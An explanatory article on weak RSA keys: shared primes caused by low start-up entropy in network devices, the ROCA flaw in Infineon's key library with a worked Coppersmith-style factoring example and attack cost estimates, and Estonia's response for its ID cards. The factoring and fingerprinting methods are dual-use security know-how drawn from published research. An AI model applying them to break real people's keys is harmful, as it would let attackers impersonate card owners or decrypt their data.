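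Lenstra and colleagues did not publish which devices or users had the weak keys and could not explain how the keys had arisen. Heninger and colleagues traced weak keys to products from 54 manufacturers, mostly from names in the certificates and from login pages. Forty-one of these manufacturers had made devices with factorable keys. The largest group was a line of Juniper firewalls, of which the scan found 46,993. The researchers factored the keys of 12,688 of these firewalls (27%), and 59% of the factored keys had one prime in common.

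Both studies found 36 moduli made from every possible pair of nine primes. Lenstra and colleagues could think of no explanation other than very poor seeding or deliberate wrongdoing. Heninger and colleagues found the pattern in IBM cards for managing servers remotely, and all 576 cards in their data had one of the 36 keys. *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* (Hastings, Fried and Heninger, 2016) attributes the pattern to a bug in the code that generated the primes.

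A shared prime can also reveal a shared supplier. Hastings and colleagues found certificates from Dell printers that shared primes with Xerox devices, and product reviews indicated that Xerox had made the printers. They also found one of the 36 IBM moduli in 2,441 certificates from Siemens building-control systems.

The two groups disagreed about what their results implied for RSA. *Ron was wrong, Whit is right*, a 2012 preprint by Lenstra, Hughes and colleagues, argued that RSA is significantly riskier than methods such as DSA because an RSA key needs two secret primes that nobody else has chosen. The peer-reviewed version omits this claim from its conclusion. Heninger and colleagues blamed the implementations and considered DSA the greater worry, since a single predictable or repeated k can expose even a well-generated DSA key. Heninger's group has the better evidence because it collected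 9.1 million SSH signatures, while Lenstra's group examined only keys and could not have seen this failure.

It is less clear how much harm the weak keys could do. Browser-trusted authorities had signed only two of the factorable TLS certificates in the Heninger scan, and both had expired. Most of the others protected login pages for routers and similar equipment. Lenstra and colleagues saw more reason for concern, because someone other than the owner had signed 617 of the unexpired end-user certificates with factored 1024-bit moduli. The login pages matter too, since an attacker who decrypts a connection to a firewall may learn the administrator's password. Hastings and colleagues reported that in April 2016, 74% of the vulnerable devices supported only the older type of connection that an eavesdropper can decrypt with the private key.

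### Keys generated too soon after start-up

Network devices typically generate their keys automatically when first switched on. Many run Linux, which offered programs two sources of random numbers. /dev/random made programs wait if Linux estimated that it had too little entropy, while /dev/urandom always returned numbers immediately. All the open-source programs that Heninger and colleagues examined used /dev/urandom by default. A comment in the code of Dropbear, a small SSH server for such devices, described /dev/random as "too much hassle".

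Linux collected unpredictable data in one pool and passed it to the pool behind /dev/urandom only once it estimated that the first pool held 192 bits of entropy. On a normal Ubuntu server this happened 66 seconds after start-up, by which time the SSH server had already taken its random seed. The researchers called this delay a boot-time entropy hole.

A PC has other unpredictable inputs during this period, but a new router may have almost none. Nobody types on it, it may have no disk whose timing varies, and its clock may start from a fixed value. Linux also saves some random data at shutdown for the next start, but a new device has never shut down. Linux's developers also stopped using the timing of hardware interrupts as a source of randomness in 2009, apparently because an attacker might be able to observe or control it.

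Heninger and colleagues tested whether this could make the output predictable by switching off the inputs that a small device might lack and starting a PC 1,000 times. Each time, /dev/urandom produced the same stream of numbers. Only the amount that other programs read from the stream before the SSH server did varied. This resulted in 27 different seeds, the most common of which occurred 23.7% of the time.

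Predictable seeds explain identical keys, but they do not explain why two keys would have one prime in common and differ in the other. If a program derived both primes from one seed, devices with the same seed would generate the same key. OpenSSL, however, also mixes the current time in seconds into its internal pool whenever it draws a random number, and it draws dozens to hundreds of numbers while searching for two primes. The result for two devices in the same initial state depends on when the clock moves to the next second:

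- If it does not change before both primes are finished, the devices generate identical keys.
- If it changes during the search for p, both primes will usually differ.
- If it changes during the search for q, the devices have the same p but can have different values of q.

The researchers generated 14 million keys with a simulated clock to test how timing led to shared primes. On a fast machine that started early in a second, OpenSSL finished both primes before the clock changed, so keys repeated but never shared just one prime. Keys that shared only one prime, and could therefore be factored, appeared when the program started closer to the next second. On slower simulated machines, a wider range of starting times produced these keys, and on the slowest the range covered almost the whole second. The slow processors in network devices therefore make the fault more likely.

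The extra input made matters worse in one respect, because anyone who has two public keys that share a prime can break both. Identical keys endanger their owners mainly if somebody extracts the private key from one of the devices. Heninger and colleagues note that a library can avoid shared primes by deriving both of a key's primes from one seed, without adding input in between. The keys would still be weak, so the device also has to wait until it has enough entropy.

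The same lack of randomness at start-up exposed DSA keys, even on devices that had been running for a long time. The SSH server Dropbear took its seed when it started and added no fresh randomness until a counter had passed four billion. Two servers with the same seed therefore signed with the same sequence of secret numbers k. Heninger and colleagues found two such servers on the Internet and collected 50 signatures from them, which followed an identical sequence. If one server got ahead, the researchers could connect to the other until it caught up.

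### Why a single key looks sound

A matching prime is unlikely in a small test but almost certain in a large population. Suppose that a manufacturer sells 10,000 devices and that each generates its key from one of 2^20, or 1,048,576, equally likely boot states. The devices form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs. Each pair has a chance of 1 in 1,048,576 of starting in the same state, so the expected number of matching pairs is

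49,995,000 / 1,048,576 ≈ 48.

The clock then determines whether a matching pair of devices generates identical keys, keys that share one prime, or unrelated keys. A manufacturer who tests 100 devices has only 4,950 pairs and can expect 0.005 matches, so the test will almost certainly miss the problem. With 100,000 devices, the expected number is about 4,800. If the primes were properly random, nobody would ever see a match, because there are more than 2^500 primes of 512 bits.

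The 48 pairs involve only about 95 of the 10,000 devices. The other keys have no match, but an attacker who can reproduce the boot states can still list the candidate keys, as with Debian. Heninger and colleagues therefore suspect every device of a model if even two of that model's keys share a prime. In one model they could factor only 2 of 10,932 keys. They also warn that devices with an accurate clock might generate keys that are all different but depend only on the start-up time, and comparing keys would not reveal this weakness. Some real boot states are more likely than others, which produces extra matches, as happened with the Juniper firewalls.

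A key that shares a prime with another key shows no flaw when examined alone. Its primes are real primes of the right length, and no test of the modulus can reveal that another device chose one of them too. Lenstra and colleagues cite an analysis which concluded that keys from standard RSA generation have almost maximal entropy. They accept this conclusion but note that it holds only for each key in isolation. Some other faults are visible in a single key. *Factoring RSA Keys with Many Zeros* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes a search of the large key collection behind Böck's badkeys program, which found moduli with regularly spaced blocks of zeros.

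A key can also become insecure long after its owner made it. If a device sold years later generates a key with one of the same primes, anyone with both public keys can factor the older modulus too. Destroying the new key does not help if somebody has kept a copy of its public key. Heninger and colleagues set up a website where owners could check whether a key was on their list of known weak keys. Comparing a new key with all 11 million moduli would have taken about 190 seconds, too long for a busy public service.

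### Taiwan's identity cards

Hastings and colleagues report that Bernstein, Chang and colleagues also compared keys from Taiwan's national smart cards, known as Citizen Digital Certificate cards, and found a flaw in their random number generation. *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (2013) presents this work. The cards had been certified, but certification evidently had not ensured that every card generated unpredictable primes.

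The paper's subtitle, *Coppersmith in the Wild*, refers to Don Coppersmith's method for factoring a modulus when enough bits of one of its primes are known. This method extends the attack to primes that are only partly alike, which a failing generator can also produce and which batch GCD does not detect. In the 2012 scan, for example, 86 devices from one manufacturer, Sentry, had primes with 160 of their 512 bits in common. If the primes that batch GCD does recover follow a pattern, an attacker can use it to guess part of another card's prime and then find the rest with Coppersmith's method. Infineon's ROCA flaw, which also affected certified identity cards, was caused instead by primes that had a special form but were not shared.

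### Repairs and later scans

Linux developers published a patch in July 2012 with several measures against the entropy gap. Two years later they added a function called getrandom(), which makes a program wait only if the random number generator has not yet been properly seeded. These changes help only devices whose manufacturers adopt the newer software.

Between February and June 2012, the researchers notified 61 manufacturers, 37 of them about weak RSA keys. They found security contacts on company websites for only 13, so they wrote to general addresses at most of the others. Five of the 37 published an advisory, and roughly half never replied.

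Hastings and colleagues tracked the devices in scans from July 2010 to May 2016, collecting 81.2 million distinct RSA moduli and factoring 313,330 of them. The number of vulnerable hosts rose for years after the disclosure. Juniper published its advisories in 2012, but the number of its firewalls with weak keys kept growing for about two years. Of roughly 34,000 addresses that had a weak Juniper key at some point, 1,100 later switched to a sound key, while 1,200 switched from a sound key to a weak one. This suggests that different devices were using the same address at different times, so the 1,100 switches are weak evidence that devices were repaired. After the Debian bug, by contrast, most owners of web servers replaced their weak keys within six months.

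The number of devices with weak keys fell most in April 2014, when Heartbleed, an OpenSSL bug that leaked the contents of memory, was widely publicized. Nearly 30,000 Juniper devices disappeared from the scans, including more than 9,000 with weak keys. Juniper said the models with weak keys did not have the Heartbleed bug, so their owners had probably taken them offline or blocked outside access for another reason. Some devices also reportedly crashed when people scanned them for Heartbleed.

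Meanwhile, some new products had the old flaw. The first vulnerable Huawei devices appeared in April 2015, almost three years after the Linux patch, and Huawei issued a fix in August 2016. The number of weak keys from D-Link, which had not replied in 2012, grew from very few to many thousands. For most other manufacturers, the number eventually declined. Hastings and colleagues suspect that newer products contained the patched version of Linux, but they could not test this.

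For *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* (2019), Kilgallin and Vasko analysed 75 million certificates that their employer, the security company Keyfactor, had collected from Internet scans between 2015 and 2019. They broke the keys of 1 in 172, but only five in a sample of 100 million certificates from Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that trusted authorities issue. Half of all the broken certificates carried the name of one large network equipment manufacturer that the earlier researchers had already notified.

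| Study and data | Unit | Weak | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heninger and colleagues, October 2011 | TLS hosts | 64,081 | 12.8 million | 0.50% |
| Hastings and colleagues, 2010–2016 | RSA moduli | 313,330 | 81.2 million | 0.39% |
| Hastings and colleagues, 2010–2016 | web certificates | 1,441,437 | 65.3 million | 2.2% |
| Hastings and colleagues, April 2016 | web hosts | 59,628 | 38.0 million | 0.16% |
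| Kilgallin and Vasko, Internet scans | certificates | about 436,000 | 75 million | 0.58% |
| Kilgallin and Vasko, transparency logs | certificates | 5 | 100 million | 0.000005% |

(Hastings and colleagues give the share of weak moduli as 0.37%, but their counts imply 0.39%.)

The rates differ partly because the studies count different things. In the 2016 study, the rate is much higher for certificates than for moduli because the same weak key often appears in several certificates. Data from several years also include devices that have since gone offline. The two rows for hosts are the most comparable, since each describes the Internet at a single point in time. Between 2011 and 2016, the share of weak hosts fell by more than two thirds, mainly because the scans found three times as many hosts while the number of weak ones hardly changed.

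The choice of population has an even larger effect. Internet scans include routers and cameras with self-signed certificates, while the transparency logs contain mostly certificates for public websites, whose keys come from ordinary servers with plenty of entropy. Kilgallin and Vasko's 1 in 172 (0.58%) is also slightly too high because, to save computing time, they left out of the 2019 scan keys they had already found to be sound. The effect is small, since their scans from 2015 to 2017 alone give 0.56%.

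SandboxAQ's later survey, *Surveying public keys used on the Internet*, ran batch GCD on millions of RSA keys and, apart from the old Debian keys, found none that it could split into large primes. It also found no weaknesses in millions of keys from recent transparency logs, and credits the logs with making authorities examine keys more carefully. The logs may have helped, but factorable keys in trusted certificates were already rare before the logs existed, when the 2011 scan found two among almost two million.

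SandboxAQ's result is encouraging for devices too, but it does not show that the fault has disappeared from them. The chance of finding a shared prime depends on the number of pairs of keys, and a collection one tenth the size of another contains only about one hundredth as many pairs. A small sample of a device model can therefore contain no shared primes even if every unit generates its key from one of the same few boot states.

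## The ROCA flaw in Infineon's RSA key generation

Infineon makes security chips for smart cards, laptops and identity documents, and supplies an RSA library to run on them. From 2012 at the latest, this library generated keys that an attacker can break using only the public key. The flaw was in how the library turned random numbers into primes, so it weakened every RSA key the library generated. The chips' random number generators were sound. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) worked out the structure of these primes and a practical way to factor the keys. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2017-15361 and is usually called ROCA, after the paper's title.

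### A shortcut to prime numbers

A program that needs a prime normally draws random numbers of the right length until one passes a primality test. A 2048-bit key needs two 1024-bit primes, but only about one in 710 numbers of that length is prime, and each test is slow on a smart card. Most candidates are divisible by a small prime such as 3 or 5, so a program can save much of the work by testing only numbers with no small prime factors. Among 1024-bit numbers with no prime factor up to 701, about one in 60 is prime.

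Infineon's library found such numbers with a formula. All of its primes have the form

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M),

where M is the product of the first n primes and "mod" again means the remainder after division. The chip chose k and a at random. M depends on the length of the key. For 512-bit keys it is the product of the first 39 primes, from 2 to 167, and for 2048-bit keys it is the product of the first 126, from 2 to 701. Since 65537 is itself a prime and is not among the factors of M, none of those factors divides any power of it. Adding a multiple of M doesn't change that, so every candidate is free of small factors from the start. Nemec and colleagues, who never saw the library's code, think that speed was the most likely reason for the formula.

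A small example uses M = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. Because 65537 = 312 × 210 + 17, the powers of 65537 leave the same remainders as the powers of 17 when divided by 210. With k = 6 and a = 1, the formula gives p = 6 × 210 + 17 = 1277. With k = 7 and a = 3, 17³ = 4913 leaves a remainder of 83, so q = 7 × 210 + 83 = 1553. Both numbers are prime, and their product is the modulus N = 1,983,181.

When the powers of 17 are divided by 210, the remainders repeat after only 12 steps, so the only possible values are 1, 17, 47, 79, 83, 109, 121, 143, 151, 167, 169 and 173. But a number not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 can leave any of 48 remainders, so the formula can never produce three quarters of the otherwise suitable numbers. With the much larger M of a real key, it misses almost all of them.

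Joye and Paillier had published a similar method for small devices in 2006, and it does not have this defect. *Factorization of widely used RSA moduli*, a set of slides by Nemec, Sýs and colleagues, attributes the difference to the starting value. Joye and Paillier start from a random remainder and multiply it repeatedly by a constant until they reach a prime. With M = 210, a random start could lead to any of the 48 remainders. Infineon's version always started from 65537, so it could reach only powers of 65537. Joye and Paillier's method loses about half a bit of entropy.

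Infineon's version lost far more entropy. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits and M has 219. That leaves 37 bits for k, and a can produce about 2^62 different remainders, so each prime has at most 37 + 62 = 99 bits of entropy, compared with nearly 250 for a random prime of the same length. Listing 2^99 candidates at a million per second would still take about 2 × 10^16 years, and a prime in a 2048-bit key has about 310 bits of entropy. Simple enumeration, which broke Debian's keys, is therefore impractical here, and an attack has to exploit the form of the primes.

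### The fingerprint in the public key

The modulus N has the same form as its primes, because multiplying 65537^a by 65537^b gives another power of 65537, 65537^(a+b). N therefore also leaves one of the permitted remainders. In the example, 17 × 83 = 1411, which leaves 151 when divided by 210, as does the modulus 1,983,181. Anyone who has N can check its remainder without knowing p or q.

The modulus 2021 leaves 131, which is not among the 12 remainders, so this method cannot have produced it. But 1591 leaves 121, which is among them, even though its primes, 37 and 43, do not have the special form. With M = 210, one in four ordinary moduli passes by chance. A larger M makes such accidents much rarer:

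| Primes multiplied to give M | Remainders possible for ordinary moduli | Remainders possible for Infineon moduli | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 7 | 48 | 12 | 1 in 4 |
| 2 to 11 | 480 | 12 | 1 in 40 |
| 2 to 13 | 5,760 | 12 | 1 in 480 |
| 2 to 17 | 92,160 | 24 | 1 in 3,840 |
| 2 to 167 | about 2^216 | about 2^62 | 1 in 2^154 |

Including 11 as a factor in the product makes ten times as many remainders possible for an ordinary modulus. But an Infineon modulus still has only 12 possible remainders, because the powers of 65537 leave remainders that alternate between 10 and 1 when divided by 11, which fits into the existing cycle of 12. The number 1591 no longer passes, because it leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11.

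The test can use the product of the primes up to 167 for keys of every length, because the larger values of M are all multiples of it. Nemec and colleagues ran the test on 3 million keys from the library and a million from OpenSSL, and it classified all of them correctly. The chance of a false match is 1 in 2^154, so in practice a match proves that a key has this structure. The test takes microseconds because M has only small factors, which let the program find the exponent in small pieces.

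This makes weak Infineon keys much easier to recognise than weak Debian keys or keys with shared primes, because the test needs only one public key, without a blacklist or other keys for comparison. The test helps owners, but it also lets attackers pick out the weak keys in a large collection before spending money on factoring.

### Finding the rest of the prime

A match shows that a key is weak but does not reveal its primes. To find p, an attacker guesses a. A correct guess gives the remainder of p after division by M, leaving only k unknown. Coppersmith's method, which also broke some of Taiwan's identity-card keys, needs only half of a prime's bits to find the rest. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) traces how later work adapted the method to a known remainder. The adapted method needs a divisor with at least about a quarter as many bits as N, which is again half the length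 of p.

The small key shows the idea. Suppose the attacker has guessed correctly that p leaves 17 when divided by 210, so that p = 210k + 17. An 11-bit prime is smaller than 2048, so k is at most 9. The expression 210x + 17 equals p when x = k, and N is a multiple of p too. The attacker combines the two into a polynomial with small coefficients, in this case

g(x) = 27x² − 182x + 120.

It is a combination of them because

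210² · g(x) = (210x + 17)(5670x − 38,679) + 3N.

When x = k, both terms on the right are multiples of p, so g(k) is too. But g(x) is between −183 and 669 for whole numbers x from 0 to 9, and p is at least 1024, so g(k) must be 0. The attacker can therefore solve 27x² − 182x + 120 = 0 with the quadratic formula, which gives x = 6 and x = 20/27. Since k is a whole number, k = 6 and p = 6 × 210 + 17 = 1277. Dividing N by 1277 gives q = 1553.

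In an attack on a real key, the polynomial has a higher degree, and the LLL algorithm searches for suitable coefficients. If the guess of a is wrong, the result does not divide N, and the attacker tries the next value.

Using M itself, a 2048-bit key would take up to 2^255 guesses. But M has 971 bits for such a key, and Coppersmith's method needs only about 512. Nemec and colleagues therefore replaced M with a smaller number, M′, the product of only some of M's prime factors. A prime that equals a power of 65537 modulo M also equals one modulo M′. The powers of 65537 repeat sooner modulo M′, which leaves fewer remainders to guess.

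The choice of factors to drop makes a large difference. For 512-bit keys, removing 167 cuts the number of remainders by a factor of 83 and shortens the known part by 7.4 bits. Removing 103 and 137 together cuts the number only by a factor of 17 and shortens the known part by 13.8 bits. The researchers began by repeatedly dropping the factors that gave the best reduction in remainders for the bits lost, then searched for improvements nearby. They kept M′ above the minimum size because Coppersmith's method gets slower as the known part shrinks. For 2048-bit keys they settled on an M′ of about 553 bits. An attacker then needs at most 2^34.3 (about 21 billion) guesses, each taking a fifth of a second. The search for M′ is needed only once for each key length.

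### What it costs to break a key

The table gives the researchers' worst-case estimates. On average, an attacker needs half as long. The times are for one core of a 2014 server processor, and the prices are for rented Amazon machines in 2017.

| Key length | Guesses | Time on one core | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2^19.2 | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 bits | 2^29.0 | 97.1 days | $76 |
| 2048 bits | 2^34.3 | 140.8 years | $40,305 |
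| 4096 bits | 2^55.1 | 1.28 billion years | $366 billion |

The guesses are independent, so a thousand cores work a thousand times faster than one and can factor a 2048-bit key in less than two months. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure for a key of this length, under 100 years on one core. That matches the estimate of 46 years on two cores of Amazon's somewhat faster processors.

The researchers factored several randomly chosen keys of 512 and 1024 bits, but a random 2048-bit key would have taken too long. For that size, they generated 137,000 keys on an affected card and exported the private keys to work out how many guesses each would need. They then ran the attack on the 24 easiest, and each run finished within a week. They extrapolated the figure of 140.8 years by multiplying the number of guesses by a measured time per guess.

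Some longer keys are easier to break than shorter ones. By the same estimate, a 3072-bit key would take about 3 × 10^25 years, far longer than a 4096-bit key. The library used the same M for all lengths from 1984 to 3936 bits, so the known share of each prime shrank as keys got longer. At 3936 bits, M's 971 bits are slightly less than a quarter of the modulus (984 bits), and the attack fails. From 3968 bits, the library used a larger M, which increased the known share of each prime. For the same reason, a 1280-bit key is harder to break than a 2048-bit one. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017), the team's disclosure page, lists keys of 512 to 704, 992 to 1216 and 1984 to 2144 bits as practical to factor.

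Others soon made the attack faster. On 23 October 2017, a week after the announcement, Bernstein (2017) posted that his and Lange's version was 5 to 25% faster for 2048-bit keys. A 2019 master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *ROCA rünnaku optimiseerimine (CVE-2017-15361)*, achieved the largest reduction. It used further regularities in keys from the affected cards to cut the time on one core from 140.8 years to 35.2 for 90% of keys and to 70.4 for the rest. At 2017 prices, 35.2 years of computation would cost about $10,000.

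Breaking one Infineon key does not help break the next, so an attacker has to pay this price for every key, unlike with the Debian flaw. The flaw therefore mainly endangers people whose individual keys are worth thousands of dollars to an attacker, though 1024-bit keys are cheap enough to attack in bulk.

### From key statistics to a disclosed flaw

The discovery grew out of a study of how smart cards generate RSA keys, by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic. They were surprised to find that a public key alone can reveal which library or device made it (Švenda 2016, *USENIX Security 2016*). They compared more than 60 million new key pairs from 22 software libraries and 16 smart cards. Libraries differ, for example, in which leading bits their primes can have and in whether they avoid certain factors of p − 1. *The Million-Key Question* (Švenda, Nemec and colleagues 2016)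 reported the results in August 2016. The slides for the USENIX Security talk begin with a public key and attribute it to Infineon.

At that point the researchers knew only that the Infineon keys were distinctive. When divided by 11, their moduli left only two different remainders, 1 and 10, where ordinary keys leave ten. Divided by 37, they left three instead of 36. Divided by 7, they left all six, as ordinary keys do. If these restrictions had been unrelated, a modulus could have left 6 × 2 × 3 = 36 different remainders when divided by 7 × 11 × 37 = 2849. The researchers found six. This suggested that the remainders all came from powers of a single number, which turned out to be 65537. The researchers worked entirely from keys that they had generated on cards and exported, without taking a chip apart or reading any code.

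The researchers recognised the vulnerability at the end of January 2017 and told Infineon on 1 February, agreeing to keep it confidential for eight months. Infineon confirmed the flaw and notified affected parties. From May to October, the researchers helped Infineon and others assess the damage. On 10 October, Microsoft, Google and other vendors published advisories about the chips in laptops. The researchers announced the flaw on 16 October and released a program for detecting weak keys, but withheld the factoring method until they published the full paper on 30 October. They presented the work at a conference on 2 November.

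Those last two weeks of secrecy gained little. Bernstein and Lange read the source code of the detection program, saw the restricted remainders and guessed within a day that the library was using powers of a fixed number. The paper's announced title, which included Coppersmith's name, fitted the attack they had in mind. They then downloaded public PGP keys, picked out those with the fingerprint and identified the fixed number as 65537. Within a week of the announcement they had working attack software, though neither had worked on it full-time. They stress that this was not an independent discovery, since they had started from the team's own information.

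They also suspect that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier and were quietly exploiting it. This remains a guess, and they name no case. But the odd remainders were published in August 2016, and anyone with a few affected cards could have found them before that.

The flaw seems to have been an accident, although Bernstein and Lange observe that a designer could plant such a flaw and later pass it off as ignorance of number theory. In an interview for anarc.at's *ROCA*, which first appeared on LWN, Švenda called it "more likely to be unintentional" because its pattern was so obvious compared with that of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator whose design many cryptographers suspect of hiding a backdoor. A backdoor that anybody can detect in microseconds is of little use to the person who plants it. The similarity to Joye and Paillier's method also suggests a botched attempt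 to simplify that method.

### Laptops, tokens and signing keys

Infineon was one of the three largest makers of secure chips, and many companies built its chips into their own products. Not every Infineon chip was unsafe, since some customers wrote their own key generation and left out the RSA library. Owners could therefore learn little from a product's label, and the reliable check was to generate a key and test it. Certification was no guide either, as *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) counts ROCA among the critical flaws that researchers found in products certified at high assurance levels.

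Many laptops contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a chip that stores keys and records which software started the machine. Nemec and colleagues examined 41 laptop models with TPMs, ten of which used Infineon chips. The Infineon chips in devices from 2013 or later all generated weak keys, while those in older devices did not. TPMs that follow version 1.2 of the specification support only 2048-bit RSA keys, so their owners could not choose a safer length. An attacker who factors the chip's main storage key can decrypt everything the chip has protected with it. An attacker who factors a signing key can forge the chip's reports and make a machine with altered software appear unaltered.

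BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, can use a TPM together with a PIN. Somebody who stole the laptop and factored the TPM's storage key could decrypt the disk without the TPM checking the PIN. An additional key on a USB stick would prevent this. The researchers did not try the attack, because BitLocker's storage format is proprietary and factoring a 2048-bit key would have been expensive.

The number of weak PGP keys rose from July 2015, about when Yubico began selling the YubiKey 4, a small USB device that holds keys for email encryption and logins. The names or comments on 436 of the weak keys mentioned the device. Yubico had recommended generating keys on a computer and copying them to the YubiKey, so that owners would have a backup. Anyone who followed this advice was safe, because the flaw affected only keys generated on the device. Many owners had also chosen 4096-bit keys, which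 the attack cannot break in practice.

Developers use similar tokens to log in to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and to sign what they publish. GitHub publishes its users' public SSH keys. In February 2017 the researchers found 447 weak keys there, including 237 that were 2048 bits long, a breakable length. Some belonged to people with access to very popular projects, including libraries that other programs rely on. Anyone who factored such a key could have changed the code under the developer's name, although the project's history would have shown the change and a reviewer might have noticed it. The team found only five weak keys, all 4096 bits long, in Maven, a repository of Java software, and none among 1,080 leading Android apps and games.

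The researchers found 15 distinct weak keys among more than 100 million web certificates. Almost all of the certificates with these keys mentioned SCADA, a term for systems that monitor and control industrial equipment, or led to a website about industrial monitoring. Most of the keys had leading bits outside the range the team had seen on cards and TPMs, which suggests that a second implementation used the same prime structure.

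Repairs depended on whether a device could accept new software. Smart cards usually keep the library in read-only memory, so the owner has to replace the card, import a key generated elsewhere or switch to a method other than RSA. Yubico does not allow changes to the YubiKey 4's firmware either, and offered free replacements. Many of the TPMs accept new firmware, and Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu had released updates by the day of the announcement, so the researchers' expectation that organisations would have to replace entire laptops proved too pessimistic.

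### Counted keys and estimated keys

Nemec and colleagues could count weak keys only where they could obtain public keys. That was easy for PGP and the web but difficult for passports, payment cards and TPMs.

| Source | Examined | With the fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| PGP key server | 3.6 million RSA keys | 2,892 |
| GitHub users' SSH keys | 4.7 million | 447 |
| Maven signing keys | 16,959 | 5 |
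| Web certificates | over 100 million | 15 distinct keys |
| Estonian ID cards, random sample | 130,152 | 71,417 |
| Estonian e-residents' cards | 4,414 | 4,414 |
| Laptop models with a TPM | 41 | 10 |
| Programmable smart cards | 25 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 13 | 0 |

Not all of these keys are breakable. Only 956 of the PGP keys, for instance, have 1024 or 2048 bits. The samples in the last three rows are also too small to support strong conclusions about all laptops or cards.

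The scans add up to about 79,000 keys, most of them from Estonia, where the government later replaced or blocked the affected cards. The disclosure page gives a much higher figure of about 760,000 confirmed keys, without a breakdown. Estonia had about 750,000 affected cards, which probably account for nearly all of these keys. SC Magazine's *ROCA vulnerability threatens RSA encrypted devices on heels of KRACK scare* (2017) reported the 760,000 keys as "about 760,000 products from major vendors", including Microsoft and Google, although nobody had counted products.

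According to the disclosure page, the true number of weak keys might be 100 to 1,000 times higher, or 76 to 760 million. The paper's more cautious estimate is at least tens of millions of affected devices. Both estimates are based on how widely Infineon's chips had spread, and no later survey has confirmed either. In *DROIDCCT* (2026), a large-scale test of cryptography on Android devices, the check for ROCA keys recorded two weaknesses, and the checks for ROCA variants and Debian's old flaw recorded none.

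## How Estonia and other countries replaced flawed ID-card keys

When the researchers reported the ROCA flaw to Estonia's authorities in August 2017, about 800,000 identity cards in this country of 1.3 million people had weak keys. Estonia was able to replace the keys without replacing the cards because the chips could also generate another kind of key and owners could update their cards over the Internet. Austria, Spain and Slovakia had also issued cards with the flaw.

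### What the card's two keys do

The card is compulsory for citizens and permanent residents over 15. According to *E-voting in Estonia* (2016), its chip held two 2048-bit RSA key pairs, each with its own certificate. The owner uses the first pair to log in to websites. According to the University of Tartu course notes *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2022), the website sends the browser a random number, the owner enters a PIN, and the chip signs the number for the website to check. Other people can use this pair's public key to encrypt files for the owner.

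The second pair is for signing documents. The computer sends the chip a hash of the document, the owner enters a different PIN, and the chip signs the hash. The software then checks with the certification authority, SK ID Solutions, whether the certificate is valid, and attaches the authority's signed and dated response to the document. The signature has the same legal force as a handwritten one. Estonians also sign their online votes this way. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) explains that the ballot is first encrypted with the election committee's public key and then signed with the voter's card, like a sealed envelope inside a signed one.

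The PINs only control access to the chip, so someone who had calculated the private keys from the public ones could log in to a bank as the owner, sign a contract, decrypt files or cast a vote without the card or its PINs. Estonians relied heavily on these functions. Valtna-Dvořák (2020) reports in *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* that residents filed 98% of income tax declarations and cast about 30% of votes online.

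Anyone could get a person's public keys by looking up their certificates in a public directory by identity number. But breaking a key would have cost about $20,000 on average at 2017 prices. Forging a thousand votes would have cost about $20 million, so an attacker was more likely to target a few rich or powerful people than to try to swing an election.

### From the first warnings to the suspension

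The crisis officially began on 30 August 2017, when the Czech researchers wrote to Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), the country's cyber security agency. But officials had received earlier hints. *Cyber-lollygagging cost the state millions*, a Postimees newspaper article based on leaked letters, reports that Infineon told the cards' manufacturer, Gemalto, about the flaw on 14 June. The next evening, Gemalto's representative had a five-minute phone call with Margus Arm, the head of RIA's electronic identity department. On 19 June, RIA also received letters saying that Austria had shut down similar cards because of a risk to digital signatures.

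The Estonian agencies later said Gemalto's information had been very vague. The Austrian warning was more specific. According to Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*, the warning contained terms such as "RSA algorithm" and "asymmetric crypto library", but RIA decided it did not concern Estonian cards. RIA later admitted the flaw was the same.

Postimees suspects that the state kept quiet to protect its reputation, because Estonia was about to take over the EU Council presidency. The newspaper has no direct evidence of this motive, and a misjudged warning would explain the delay equally well. In August, Petr Švenda, one of the researchers, wondered why Estonia had still done nothing. He mentioned the flaw to a RIA employee he knew from a programming project, who suggested sending RIA the details.

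On 5 September 2017, six days after it received the findings, RIA announced in *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017) that almost 750,000 cards were affected, and called the risk theoretical. RIA also restricted access to the directory of public keys, which made keys harder to collect but did not affect copies people already had, such as the certificates that Arnis Parsovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, had been analysing.

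The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian consultancy, reported that the State Election Committee would not cancel online voting in the local elections due in October. Forging each vote would have been expensive, which supports the decision as far as large-scale fraud is concerned, but a few votes could still have been forged.

When the researchers announced the flaw on 16 October, officials said it gave them no reason to suspend any certificates. RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* (2017) quotes Arm as saying the cards "continue to be safe". The full paper, which included the factoring method, came out on 30 October. Three days later, Prime Minister Jüri Ratas announced that the state would suspend the certificates of up to 760,000 cards at midnight on 3 November. In AFP's *Estonia blocks electronic ID cards over identity-theft risk* (2017), he says he knows of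 no identity theft but that the threat "has become real".

Calling the cards "safe" in October was misleading, because RIA had known since August that an attacker could calculate the private keys. *Estonian eID cryptography mess* (2017), by the digital-rights organisation EDRi, criticises the police for going further and calling the cards "completely secure". The September announcement shows that the article is wrong to accuse Estonia of waiting a month and a half before telling the public.

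### Elliptic-curve keys on the same chips

Replacing all the cards would have taken at least a year, according to *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, a case study by Cybernetica, an Estonian company that worked on the repair. The state would have had to choose a new chip, program and certify it, and hand out the cards at police offices. Owners could not import sound RSA keys from a computer, because legally binding signatures required keys that were generated on the card and never left it. The chip could not generate longer, 3072-bit RSA keys, but it did support elliptic-curve cryptography.

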